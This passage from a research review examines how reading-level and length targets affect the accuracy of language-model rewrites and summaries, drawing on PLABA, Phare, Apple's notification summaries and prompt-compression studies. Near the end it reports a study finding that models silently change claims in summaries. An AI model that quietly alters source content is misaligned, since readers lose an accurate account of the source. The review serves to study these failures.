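People also make mistakes when they simplify text, so comparing models with them gives some idea of how many errors come from the difficulty of the task itself. The best figures come from PLABA, a contest held at the US Text Retrieval Conference in 2023 and 2024, in which teams built systems to rewrite biomedical abstracts for the general public. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (Ondov, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. Each system had to rewrite the abstracts sentence by sentence, so the raters could see which source sentence each statement came from.

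In 2023, science writers rated a sample of the rewrites without knowing which ones people had written. They scored faithfulness separately from completeness (how much of the source the rewrite keeps). The scores here run from 0 to 100.

| | Simplicity | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best system, a prompted language model | 91.5 | 96.6 | 98.7 |
| Average of four human versions | 93.6 | 96.3 | 96.2 |
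| Simplest human version | 97.3 | 93.2 | 92.7 |
| Least simple human version | 89.6 | 99.2 | 99.2 |

The best system was about as faithful as the human writers and kept slightly more of the content, but its text was a little harder to read. The human versions show some sign of a trade-off, since the simplest one lost the most content and the least simple one lost hardly any. The trade-off isn't strict, though, since another human version scored 96.7 for simplicity and 97.9 for faithfulness.

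The 2024 contest had 19 submissions and 400 abstracts. The most accurate system scored 97.7 for accuracy but only 48.8 for simplicity, so it avoided errors partly by simplifying very little. The simplest system scored 92.3 for simplicity and 93.1 for accuracy, but its completeness was 81.2, more than 13 points below the most accurate system's. The simpler text was therefore slightly less accurate and much less complete, but the two systems come from different teams, so this is only indirect evidence about what happens when one model gets an easier target. Across all the systems and abstracts, Ondov and colleagues found no strong correlation between simplicity and accuracy.

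The researchers also report that the most fluent systems were generally highly factual, which is encouraging because smooth writing can hide errors. There were exceptions, including a 2023 system that scored 87 for fluency and 19 for faithfulness. The researchers still found large, convincing hallucinations, even though the systems rewrote one source sentence at a time.

In *Making Knowledge Accessible*, Githinji, Melliou and colleagues (2025) compared two mid-sized models, Mistral-Small 3 24B and Qwen2.5 32B, with human simplifiers. They asked the models to rewrite biomedical abstracts for a reader with a basic high school education and to label each change. Both models mostly replaced jargon with simpler terms. According to the labels, Mistral's next most common choices were to leave out details or keep the original wording, while Qwen more often added an explanation or made a concept more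 general. These patterns suggest more omissions from Mistral and more unsupported content from Qwen, but the labels are the models' own descriptions of their edits, and the researchers did not count errors.

They relied instead on automatic scores. Mistral and the human writers scored 0.91 on BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts by their meaning in context, and Qwen scored 0.89. Adding a correct definition can lower this score, as can adding an invented fact, so Qwen's lower result doesn't show that it fabricated more. The scores hint more clearly at omission. The models shortened the abstracts while the human writers lengthened them, and shorter model rewrites tended to be less similar to the source (a correlation of 0.6 between length and similarity, against 0.2 for the human versions).

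### Why the results differ

Differences in model strength explain part of the disagreement. The clearest evidence comes from Bulla and colleagues, who gave four models the same questions and prompts and found that only the small one became significantly less accurate. BART, which produced the worst effects in 2021, is far weaker than any of them. Lee and colleagues tested only GPT-4 Turbo, so their eleventh-grade limit describes one model from 2024, and a stronger model might do better at seventh grade. Researchers would still need to test this on radiology reports, because answering a question correctly is a different skill from preserving a source.

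Accuracy also depends on the distance between source and target, but school grades measure only part of that distance. When Lee and colleagues moved reports down by two grades, the share of accurate rewrites changed little. A move of about six grades produced potentially serious errors in a fifth of rewrites. Will and colleagues' leaflets dropped by 2.5 to 4.5 grades and had far fewer reported errors. But leaflets already explain most of their terms, while radiology reports are terse notes between doctors. A model putting "degenerative spondylolisthesis, C3/4" into everyday words has to work out what the note means and how much to explain.

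Some studies also tested less simplification than they appear to. The retinal texts were supposed to be at seventh-grade level, but ChatGPT's and Copilot's came out above tenth. In the VISTA experiment, GPT-o1's lay summaries gained less than three points of reading ease. Prompts that don't name a level may change the text even less. *Development, optimization, and preliminary evaluation of a novel artificial intelligence tool* reports that asking a model to simplify radiology reports lowered the typical grade from 13.7 to 11.3, while a prompt that named fifth grade lowered it to 6.2. A study that only asks a model to "simplify" could therefore be testing roughly the level at which Lee and colleagues found little loss. Re-RIGHT, a project on rewriting to set levels, found that current models often miss the easiest ones, so the level of the output still needs to be measured, even with newer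 models.

When the reading level was calculated in advance, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 nearly always wrote in the right band and stayed accurate, so missing the target can't explain every case in which accuracy held up.

The studies also differ in which errors they could have found.

| Study | Source to check against | Content the model added | Content the model left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devaraj and colleagues | Yes | Noted, no counts | Noted, no counts |
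| Lee and colleagues | Yes | No category | Counted at seventh grade, if it could affect care |
| Will and colleagues | Yes | Only if it changed the message | No separate count |
| Ondov and colleagues | Yes | Part of the faithfulness or accuracy score | Completeness score |
| Githinji and colleagues | Yes | No count | No count |
| Cohen and colleagues | No | Only if medically wrong | Completeness score |
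| Bulla and colleagues | No | Only if medically wrong | Score for unanswered questions |

A model that drops half of a leaflet but gets everything else right would score almost perfectly under Will and colleagues' definition of accuracy, but badly for completeness in PLABA. Similarly, adding a sentence that the source doesn't support would not lower a model's score in Bulla and colleagues' study as long as the sentence was medically correct.

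Rewrites need checking for both fabricated and lost content, because an easier target can make a text shorter or longer. Will and colleagues' leaflets shrank by roughly half or more, so they are more likely to be missing something. In *Generative Pre-trained Transformer 4 makes cardiovascular magnetic resonance reports easy to understand*, GPT-4 rewrote heart-scan reports from about tenth-grade to fifth-grade level, and the average length rose from 216 words to 361. Many of the extra words may be useful explanations, but unsupported content is also most likely to be found among them.

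None of the seven studies in the table counts added and missing content separately at several reading levels of the same source. Lee and colleagues' design could do this with one more error category and a full error count at every level, instead of only at the seventh.

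## Setting a length: what happens to accuracy as the target gets shorter

A length limit is easier to check than a reading level because anyone can count words, but its effect on accuracy is harder to determine. In one recent experiment, a 50-word limit seemed to make summaries more faithful, though the improvement depends on one of five judge models. In another, an instruction to be brief made models more likely to present false stories as true, but that experiment tested answers to questions, not rewrites. The two results therefore conflict less than they seem to. The VISTA experiment can't settle the matter because nobody scored its shortened summaries for faithfulness.

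### A 50-word limit on Arabic summaries

In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026) had language models summarise 100 Arabic articles from two collections, one of BBC news stories and the other of Saudi privacy policies. Six models wrote summaries of any length, and five of them also wrote summaries of at most 50 words. Five judge models compared each summary with its article and labelled it accurate, inaccurate or not a summary.

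Without a length limit, 7.20 percent of the verdicts were unfaithful. With a limit, 5.04 percent were unfaithful, a reduction of about 30 percent. The researchers recommend length limits as a way to make models more faithful without retraining them.

The 50-word condition doesn't include Jais-70B, a model that specialises in Arabic. Excluding it from both conditions makes the comparison fairer but barely affects the result, a fall from 7.28 to 5.04 percent. Separating the verdicts by judge changes the result substantially.

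| Judge model | Unfaithful, no limit | Unfaithful, 50-word limit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.4% (67) | 2.2% (11) |
| ALLaM | 3.2% (16) | 3.2% (16) |
| Claude 3.5 | 1.2% (6) | 0.6% (3) |
| GPT-4o | 0.8% (4) | 1.0% (5) |
| Jais-70B | 17.8% (89) | 18.2% (91) |
| **All five judges** | **7.28% (182)** | **5.04% (126)** |
| **All except Llama** | **5.75% (115)** | **5.75% (115)** |

*Recalculated from the paper's results for the five models tested in both conditions. Each judge assessed 500 summaries per condition, and the number it found unfaithful is in brackets.*

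Llama flagged 56 fewer summaries as unfaithful under the limit, which accounts for the entire difference because the changes in the other four judges' verdicts cancel out. Without Llama's verdicts, no summarising model's rate changes by more than three-quarters of a percentage point, and three of the five rates go up.

A drop from 67 to 11 is too large to be chance, so the limit must have changed something that affected Llama's verdicts. Llama may have caught real errors in the longer summaries that the other judges missed, or it may have marked those summaries down for a reason unrelated to accuracy. The judges disagree too much to settle this. Of the same 500 summaries written without a limit, GPT-4o rejected 4 and Jais-70B rejected 89. One researcher informally checked about 100 outputs from each part of the study, but the team did not measure the judges against human ratings. They used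 GPT-4o as the reference judge, and by its verdicts the number of unfaithful summaries rose from 4 to 5 with the limit.

Even a real fall in the share of unfaithful summaries would need correcting for length before it could show that shorter summaries are more accurate. Each verdict covers a whole summary, so one mistake makes a summary unfaithful even if everything else in it is right, and a shorter summary has fewer places for a mistake. Alotaibi and colleagues accept that this explains part of the improvement. They argue that it can't explain all of it, partly because Jais-70B's share of unfaithful summaries rose under the limit, from 15.67 to 18.2 percent.

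That argument is based on a misreading of their own results. The two percentages are the rates at which Jais-70B, acting as a judge, rejected summaries. As a summariser, it had an error rate of 6.8 percent with no length limit, and it wrote no summaries with a limit.

A similar mix-up affects the evidence on omissions. The researchers measured a form of claim recall by having models list the claims in each article and check how many each summary supported. ALLaM, another Arabic model, gave an average score of 0.798 as a judge, but the researchers cite this as ALLaM's own result and as a sign that short summaries can keep the essential information. ALLaM's own summaries averaged 0.465 across all the judges, the best result of any model. GPT-4o, the strictest judge, found that the summaries kept only about 14 percent of the claims on average. None of these scores separates the 50-word summaries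 from the unlimited ones, so they can't show how much content was lost because of the limit.

The limit may also have been fairly mild. For the question-answering part, the researchers trimmed the Arabic texts to between 500 and 700 characters, very roughly 100 words. If they used the same trimmed texts for summarisation, a 50-word summary would have a compression ratio of about 0.5. Many real requests, such as a one-paragraph summary of a ten-page report, require much more compression.

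The limit made almost no difference for four of the five judges. This is some evidence that a moderate cut doesn't harm faithfulness, but very little evidence that it helps.

### Brief answers to questions

The contrary result comes from *Phare*, a set of safety tests developed at Giskard, a company that tests AI systems. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models 876 prompts in English, French and Spanish, based mostly on satirical news. About half of the prompts included an instruction to be concise, such as to answer "briefly" or "in a few words". The rest had a neutral instruction or none.

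One of the questions, based on a satirical story, was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National, a far-right party, won the elections. A model that failed the test answered that Italy would send its Carabinieri, and added that the two countries' leaders had confidentially agreed to this. Three judge models decided by majority vote whether each answer presented the satire as fact.

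The concise instructions made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting the false stories, by up to 20 percent. The 11 included GPT-4o and all three Claude models tested. GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 27B showed no significant change, so being larger or stronger did not clearly protect a model.

Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, attributes the result to the space a correction needs. A model has to identify the false assumption, explain what is wrong with it and give the right information. With only a few words available, it has room only for a short invented answer or an unhelpful refusal, and it tends to give the invented answer.

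This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, and a correction can be as short as "No country did." The judges' instructions allowed an answer to pass if it simply said that the event never happened or that the model knew nothing about it. Perhaps asking for a few words also suggests that the user expects a name or a date, which would make models less likely to question the premise even when they have room to.

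In either case, the 20 percent isn't an estimate of how many errors appear when a model shortens a text, because the models in Phare had no source and had to rely on their training, whereas a model that rewrites a text has the facts in the source. The nearest equivalent in rewriting, which Phare did not test, is a source that mentions a false belief in order to correct it. For example, a leaflet might say "Many people take antibiotics for a cold, but antibiotics don't work against viruses". A rewrite that keeps only the first half would be short and accurate, but could leave the reader thinking that antibiotics treat colds.

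The models in the test date from 2024 and early 2025. Giskard later added newer ones, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reports that the newest flagship models were not significantly more factual than their predecessors from 18 months earlier. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were better at rejecting false claims that a user stated openly, but no better at noticing false assumptions built into a question. The update gives no new figures for instructions to be concise, so it is unclear whether newer models react to them in the same way.

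### The cost of long outputs

Short targets can carry some risk, but a generous word limit is not necessarily safer. Longer texts have problems of their own, especially towards the end.

*Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on summarising documents of about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The long summaries could be up to 30 percent of the length of the source. The researchers broke each summary into claims and scored every claim against the source from 0 to 1 with an entailment model, a program that estimates whether one text follows from another. They divided each summary into five equal parts and compared the average scores of the parts.

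| Model | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

*Long summaries of Wikipedia articles, averaged here over the eight source lengths in the paper.*

Llama's summaries became steadily less faithful from beginning to end. Summaries by Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini also tended to be least faithful at the end, but Mistral's did not. Llama's summaries of scientific papers and government reports declined in the same way as its others. Summaries of 100 to 200 words also got worse towards the end, though less sharply.

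The scoring method could explain some of this. It compares each claim with one piece of the source at a time, so a closing sentence that draws on several parts of a document may score low even if it is faithful. To see whether endings are simply harder, the researchers scored human-written summaries of news articles the same way. Their scores dipped in the middle and recovered, while Llama's fell below 0.6 at the end. This makes it less likely that the scoring explains everything, although the comparison covers only one collection of texts.

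The researchers suspect that the cause is attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier piece of text when it chooses the next word. As its summary got longer, Llama gave more weight to what it had already written and so relied less on the source. Mistral's attention to each stayed about the same throughout. This contrast is suggestive, but the two models differ in many other ways.

Longer summaries were not less faithful overall. In a separate check, GPT-4 judged 79 to 87 percent of the content in Llama's long summaries to be faithful, with no downward trend as the sources grew from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The length limit grew in proportion to the source, so the longest summaries had more words but also far more to cover. The errors did shift toward the end of the summaries, where a tired human checker is likely to read least carefully.

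The most effective remedy Yang and colleagues tried was to summarise a document in sections and then merge the results. This raised the score of the last fifth from 0.64 to 0.75 and left that of the first fifth almost unchanged.

A model that writes without a source also becomes less accurate as it writes more. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at five lengths, from about 100 to 500 words. A program split the text into claims and searched for support on Wikipedia, then through Google if it found none. It found support for 94.5 percent of claims in the 100-word biographies, 92.2 percent at 200 words and 90.5 percent at about 500. For things, such as the Hendra virus, the figure fell only from 98.1 to 96.9 percent.

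The difference of four percentage points understates how many more errors a longer text contains, because a longer text also has more claims. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, a 500-word biography contains eight to nine times as many errors as a 100-word one.

The program agreed with human checkers on 89 percent of a sample of claims, so the percentages are approximate. Some of the decline could come from the checking, because longer biographies probably include more obscure details, and the program counts true details as errors if it can't find them online.

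Zhao and colleagues then looked for the cause. To test whether an early mistake leads to later ones, they changed a correct fact in the opening sentence to a false one and let GPT-4o continue from there. The remaining sentences were about as accurate as with the original opening (91.2 percent versus 90.8 percent). Having more text to build on did not lower accuracy by itself either. Accuracy fell more when the model kept writing about one topic than when it wrote about several. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o uses its high-confidence facts first and, once those run out, less certain ones, which they call "facts exhaustion".

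### When a minimum length invites padding

A minimum length could have the same effect on a rewrite. The available facts are then limited to those in the source, which may be far fewer than a model knows about a famous person. If someone asks for a 300-word rewrite of a 100-word notice, the model will soon have used everything in the notice. It can fill the remaining space by repeating itself, explaining terms, or adding statements that the notice doesn't support.

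Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for approximate lengths and gave it no source, so their experiment is only indirect evidence about rewriting to a set length. It suggests that accuracy depends less on the number of words than on whether there is enough to say. A model cutting a 2,000-word report to 500 words should not run out of material, but it almost certainly will if it has to expand a 200-word email to that length.

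Readers sometimes need extra words, such as explanations of the medical terms in a scan report. But a minimum word count only requires the model to fill the space.

### Apple's news summaries

Some of the shortest rewrites are the notification summaries that Apple has offered on its phones, tablets and computers since late 2024. Apple says the feature summarises "long or stacked notifications" so that people can understand them at a glance. When several notifications arrive from one app, the feature summarises them in one sentence, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025).

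News alerts are hard to shorten accurately. Editors have already cut each one to a sentence or less, leaving few spare words, and a stack of alerts may cover several unrelated stories.

The programmer Simon Willison (2024) gives an example of a summary that distorted the news by leaving out a few words. The *New York Times* had sent an alert about the International Criminal Court's arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister. The summary, "Netanyahu arrested", omitted the warrant and so reported an arrest that had not happened.

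Other errors are harder to explain by cutting alone. One summary of BBC alerts falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of an American health insurer, had shot himself. *Apple to Reportedly Take Another Stab at Mixing AI and News* (Pearl, 2026) lists several more errors, including false claims that a darts player had won a final he had not yet played and that the Spanish tennis player Rafael Nadal was a Brazilian who had come out as gay. The summaries appeared next to the news organisations' logos, so readers had good reason to think the BBC had reported these things.

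According to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, the broadcaster complained in December 2024 and Apple did not respond until January. Apple first promised an update to "further clarify" which text was a summary, and asked users to report anything unexpected, according to a statement quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Update Will Add Clarification to Prevent Fake Headline Confusion* (2025). Press groups objected that labelling would not correct false headlines. Later that month, after another false summary, of *Washington Post* alerts, Apple suspended the feature for news and entertainment apps and told the BBC it was working on improvements. Summaries for other apps continued but were shown in italics.

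Apple brought back news summaries in a test version of its software in July 2025 and then for all users in iOS 26. 9to5Mac reports that Apple disclosed little about its changes to the underlying model. The visible changes are a warning in red text when someone turns on news summaries and a line under each summary identifying it as Apple's. The warning was still there in August 2026, when Pearl described reports that Apple was negotiating with publishers to use their news in its Siri assistant.

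Some evidence suggests that Apple's model still fills gaps with guesses. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) tested the model by having it summarise 900 invented messages that deliberately left unclear which person a detail referred to. In 15 percent of cases, the summary connected the detail to someone anyway. Google's Gemma3-1B, a model about a third of the size, did so in 6 percent. AppleInsider points out that real messages are probably less ambiguous, so the rate in everyday use may be lower. Still, the gap between the two models suggests that writing short summaries does not make such guesses unavoidable.

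The false headlines are examples that people noticed and shared, with no count of how many summaries were correct. They also don't show how much the short length contributed to the errors, because Apple used a small on-device model that often had to combine several stories. The same model might have made some of these mistakes with twice as many words.

### Choosing a length

No study here points to a best number of words. It is more useful to start with the facts the reader needs and how many words it takes to state them. The invented drug trial from the beginning, which has a 29-word source, shows what happens when the target is too short to hold those facts.

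| Limit | Longest rewrite that seems reasonable | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words | "In a trial, the drug lowered blood pressure by 4 mmHg more than placebo. Its effect on strokes wasn't studied." | The number of participants, their condition and the length of the trial |
| 10 words | "The drug lowered blood pressure more than placebo did." | Also the size of the effect and the note about strokes |
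| 5 words | "Drug lowers blood pressure" | Also the comparison, and one result now reads as a general fact |

The 20-word version would do for most readers. Ten words can't fit both the result and the note about strokes, so someone has to decide which matters more. It is better for the person who sets the limit to decide and put the choice in the prompt than for the model to decide unseen. At five words, even a careful writer distorts the source, much as Apple's model did with the arrest warrant.

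None of these limits requires the model to invent anything. A tight limit forces it to omit content and eventually to distort it, whereas a limit that is too generous leaves room that only new material can fill. In a very short rewrite, it therefore makes sense to check whether a missing word has changed what happened, who did it or how certain it is. In a rewrite close to the length of the source or longer, the added sentences deserve the closest look.

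A length therefore works better as a maximum than as a minimum or an exact figure. "At most 150 words, and fewer if that covers everything" does not encourage padding. When a long document needs a long summary, a reasonable precaution is to ask for short summaries of its sections instead. The last part of any long output is worth checking first.

A reading level complicates the choice because explanations take up space. Explaining the dummy pill alone would use 14 of the 20 words. If a request sets both an easy reading level and a tight length, the model has to leave hard terms unexplained or drop facts to make room. If only one target is fixed, as with a clinic's sixth-grade rule, it is safer to relax the other.

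## Why models add content when a target is hard to meet

A maximum length can force a model to omit content but never to invent it, because deleting words is always enough to meet the limit. For example, a writer can cut a 300-word leaflet to 100 words by crossing out 200 of them, without adding any.

Meeting a target reading level can require a model to add content. Suppose a leaflet tells patients to watch for signs of sepsis, but they have never heard of sepsis. Deleting the sentence would make the leaflet easier to read but remove the warning. To keep the warning useful, the rewrite has to explain what sepsis is. If the original leaflet doesn't explain it, the model has to supply the explanation itself.

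If this argument is right, easier reading levels should lead models to add more unsupported content, and shorter length limits should not. The evidence is thin but roughly consistent with this. When Alotaibi and colleagues imposed a 50-word limit, faithfulness scores from four of their five judge models hardly changed. For reading level, *Faithful by Design* (2026) offers weak support. One annotator scored 51 pairs of clinical trials and model-written summaries for three audiences, including patients. The summaries scored worst on unsupported claims, averaging 1.55 on a scale from 1 (clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). Summaries for patients scored slightly lower than the others, which the paper attributes to the extra paraphrasing and inference that plain language requires. But no audience consistently got less faithful summaries, and a slight difference in so small a sample may be due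 to chance.

The argument doesn't apply to a minimum or exact length, which may require padding, or to brief answers to questions with a false premise, where there is no source text to cut. It also shows only that a model doesn't need to invent content to shorten a text. A language model shortens a text by generating a new one, so it can make errors even where deleting words would have been enough.

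### When a deletion makes a statement false

Deletion isn't always safe either. *Natural Logic for Textual Inference* (MacCartney and Manning, 2007) gives the example of a report that "no case of indigenously acquired rabies infection" had been confirmed in the past two years. Without the qualifiers, this becomes "No rabies cases have been confirmed." Nearly every word comes from the source, but the short version also rules out infections caught abroad and infections from three years ago, which the source doesn't mention.

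Dropping a qualifier usually leaves a weaker claim that is still true. If someone ate quickly, they ate. After a negative word, however, the shorter claim is stronger and may be false. "No brown dog barked" doesn't imply "no dog barked", because a black dog may have barked. MacCartney and Manning list other words with the same effect, including "few", "without", "if" and "every". "Every patient with kidney disease needs a lower dose" is safe advice, but cutting "with kidney disease" makes it unsafe.

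Some adjectives cause trouble without any negative word nearby. The phrases in this table come from *Most babies are little and most problems are huge* (Pavlick and Callison-Burch, 2016).

| Phrase | Without the adjective | Is the shorter phrase still accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Brown dog | Dog | Yes |
| Entire universe | Universe | Yes |
| Possible solution | Solution | Perhaps not, since it may not work |
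| Alleged criminal | Criminal | Perhaps not, since the person may be innocent |
| Former senator | Senator | No |

Whether a word like "local" can be deleted without changing the meaning also depends on context. Pavlick and Callison-Burch asked people about a sentence in which President Obama said the local economy was improving. Although a local economy is an economy, people did not take the sentence to mean that the economy was improving, because they expected a president talking about "the economy" to mean the national one.

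These rules are hard to apply automatically. MacCartney and Manning's program for doing so wrongly treated "former" as safe to delete. But many deletions lose nothing. In a pilot study of 500 adjective-noun pairs, Pavlick and Callison-Burch found that when a writer had used an adjective, the rest of the sentence often implied it. In a sentence about investor confidence, for instance, readers will understand "the system" as the financial system.

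Deleting whole sentences keeps the qualifiers in place but can break the links between sentences. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) asked people to check 1,600 summaries by 16 programs that only copy sentences, or parts of sentences, from news articles. The checkers found a problem in 30.3 percent. Most often, a pronoun or linking word had nothing left to refer to, which is confusing but not false. In 3.9 percent of summaries, such a word pointed to the wrong thing, and in 1.1 percent a statement had a false connection to its neighbour. The researchers class only these two kinds of error as unsupported by the source, so copying alone produced unsupported content in at most 5 percent of summaries.

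One of the articles, about Mount Everest, said that most climbers fail to reach the top but leave their trash behind, and "that's why" an Indian army team planned to collect it. One summary omitted any mention of the trash, so the climbers' failure became the reason for the expedition.

A length limit never forces a model to add anything, but a careless cut can distort what remains. A writer can avoid this by dropping the whole statement. Even a five-word version of the invented drug trial could be faithful if it said only "A trial of a drug", though readers would learn little from it. Distortion becomes hard to avoid when a very short text also has to report the main finding.

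### Six explanations and how well they are tested

In practice, models reword as they shorten or simplify. Several things can then go wrong, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

| Explanation | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| A broad everyday word replaces a technical term | Observed in rewrites; the role of negation is a matter of logic |
| A split sentence gains a subject or a cause | Plausible |
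| Two statements merge into a false relation | Observed in summaries copied from news articles; plausible for language models |
| The model imitates training examples that add facts | Observed in one small model |
| The model fills gaps in a shortened source | Tested, mostly on tasks other than rewriting |
| The model follows the instruction at the expense of the text | Tested in the training of small models and on a different task |

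### Changing words and sentences

Replacing a technical term with a broader word follows the same logic as deleting a qualifier. *HELP* (2019), a set of test sentences for such inferences, gives the rule that a more general word keeps a positive statement true and that negation reverses this. "The patient has atrial fibrillation" can become "The patient has a heart rhythm problem", which is less specific but correct. The same replacement in "The drug does not cause atrial fibrillation" produces a claim that the drug causes no heart rhythm problems. In "Everyone with atrial fibrillation should take this pill", it extends the advice to people with other heart rhythm problems.

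This kind of replacement causes errors in real rewrites, including some in Lee and colleagues' radiology study that could have affected care. The logic helps explain when a vague word does more than lose detail, but we can't use it to estimate how often models make this mistake in negative sentences.

Splitting a sentence can also lead a model to add content, because each new sentence needs a subject and short sentences sound disjointed without something to connect them. For example, a model might rewrite the invented hospital note "The patient, a smoker, was moved to intensive care after developing pneumonia" as "The patient smoked. This gave him pneumonia. Doctors moved him to intensive care." The original note doesn't say that smoking caused the pneumonia, that the patient is a man, or that doctors moved him.

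The change shortens the average sentence from 12 words to a little over 4, which by itself lowers the Flesch-Kincaid grade by three. The additions are unnecessary, since "The patient smoked. The patient got pneumonia and went to intensive care" is also short and plain. This explanation is plausible, but the example is not evidence that models often add content for this reason.

Merging instead creates a false statement by joining unrelated pieces of the source. Another summary of the Everest article put "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash". All the words are in the article, but those climbers died trying to reach the top. The summarization program could copy parts of sentences, which made this kind of error easier to make.

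Language models might make the same error when they have to fit several facts into one sentence. Retkowski and Waibel (2025), in *Zero-Shot Strategies for Length-Controllable Summarization*, asked Llama 3 8B to summarise video transcripts in a set number of sentences. One-sentence summaries averaged about 50 words, while eight-sentence summaries averaged 22 words per sentence. The model therefore responded to a sentence limit partly by putting more into each sentence. The researchers didn't check whether the longer sentences contained false relations. Apple's summaries similarly had to fit several notifications into one sentence, and the false report that Rafael Nadal was Brazilian looks like two stories run together.

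### Imitating the training examples

A model trained on source texts paired with human rewrites learns to reproduce the rewrites, including anything in them that the source doesn't contain. If the human writers regularly add a fact from elsewhere, the model can lower its loss by adding a fact of the same type, whether or not it is true.

The clearest example is the medical model that Devaraj and colleagues trained, which made up dates for the evidence. A convincing explanation is that the model was imitating the dates in its training summaries, although the researchers didn't confirm this by retraining it on summaries without dates.

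It is less clear how far this applies to chatbots, which learn from a much wider range of text. Their training data presumably includes many lay articles whose writers added background, examples and advice from their own knowledge. A request for a lay version could lead chatbots to make similar additions, but this is a guess.

### Filling gaps in a shortened source

The most direct tests of gap-filling come from research on prompt compression, which shortens a model's input to save computing time. These experiments show what can happen when a model has to work from an incomplete source, but they don't show that asking for a short rewrite has the same effect.

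Łajewska, Hardalov and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Information Preservation in Prompt Compression for LLMs*, gave Mistral 7B either a full text or a version compressed by one of two methods. xRAG encodes the whole text as a set of numbers that takes up the space of a single token, while LLMLingua deletes less informative words until about 350 tokens are left. Another model then split each output into claims and rated how well the full text supported them. The average rating, called groundedness, runs from 0 to 1.

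| Task | Full text | xRAG | LLMLingua |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising scientific papers | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Answering questions in a conversation | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Answering questions that draw on several documents | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| The same questions, with only the relevant paragraphs supplied | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Answering trivia questions | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The researchers report drops with xRAG of 30 points on the questions about several documents and around 50 points on the conversations and scientific papers, though the exact drop for papers is 58 points. Only the first row, for papers, involves rewriting a text, and the compression there was extreme because the papers averaged about 5,800 words.

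Two comparisons suggest that missing information was the cause. When the question-answering model got only the relevant paragraphs, there was less to cut, and LLMLingua didn't lower groundedness. Groundedness also hardly changed on trivia questions, which depend less on details in the supplied text. The researchers also asked the model to reconstruct texts from their xRAG codes. Only about a quarter of the names and other entities survived, and the model often made up content in place of the missing ones.

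The invented claims were hard to detect from the wording. With xRAG, the summaries' average BERTScore similarity to the papers' real abstracts fell only from 0.83 to 0.80. The model kept enough of the topic to write something that resembled the right abstract but lacked most of its facts.

A second experiment, by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) in *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models*, used gentler compression. They tested six methods with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Four of the methods removed half of the text, and the other two set the ratio automatically. The researchers labelled hallucinations by hand in samples of 120 outputs per task. When the models were given the full text, 10 percent of summaries contained a hallucination. This rose to between 13 and 23 percent with the six methods, and to 77 percent when a program deleted half the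 words at random.

Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude that lost information is a primary trigger for added content, because the models filled in incomplete sentences with content of their own. KiS, a text simplifier that rewrites the text instead of deleting words, performed worst of the six methods on every task. This is discouraging for using simplified text as a source, but KiS was one of the methods that set their own ratio, so it may have done worse because it removed more.

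Compression sometimes reduced hallucinations. On questions about long documents, 33 percent of answers contained a hallucination when the model was given the full text, compared with 24 percent when the text was compressed with LongLLMLingua, which keeps the parts most relevant to the question. Which content the compression removes seems to matter more than how much it removes.

Rewriting in stages can put a model in the same position. Someone might ask for a 100-word summary, paste it into a new conversation and ask for a version a child could read. The model then has only the summary to work from and can't recover what was cut. Staged rewriting doesn't explain the disputed claim in the VISTA experiment, because that claim was already in the first summary.

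### Following the instruction at the expense of the text

A model asked to rewrite a contract at a third-grade reading level must reach that level and keep the contract's content. If it can't do both, it may reach the level by changing the content. Some research suggests that training makes models better at one of these but worse at the other.

In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) first trained LLaMA-7B on tasks with a supplied text, such as summarising news and answering questions from passages. They then trained it further on general instructions, leaving out every example that came with a text. Its instruction-following score rose from 0.30 to 0.74, but its faithfulness on summaries and full-sentence answers, as measured by an entailment model, fell from 0.82 to 0.55.

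Faithfulness fell substantially even among outputs no longer than the human-written ones, though it fell further in the long ones, so length alone doesn't explain the result. The test prompts included the instruction "Do not include new information", which the model that was better at following instructions in general followed less well. Conversely, training Vicuna-7B, a model already tuned for chat, on tasks with a supplied text made it more faithful but lowered its instruction-following score by 38 percent.

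This is good evidence that the two skills can compete during training, but the models were small and are now old. The competition may also be avoidable. *Context-DPO* (2024) reports that training models to stick to a supplied text also made them better at following instructions. But the instructions in that test were to use edited facts from the prompt, which is close to faithfulness itself, so the result contradicts the earlier evidence less than it seems to.

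*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) attributes a related problem, silent changes in summaries, to alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as people want. Each test document contains a core claim that may be false or controversial. A summary counts as faithful only if it keeps the claim's meaning and strength, so a model that quietly corrects the claim fails.

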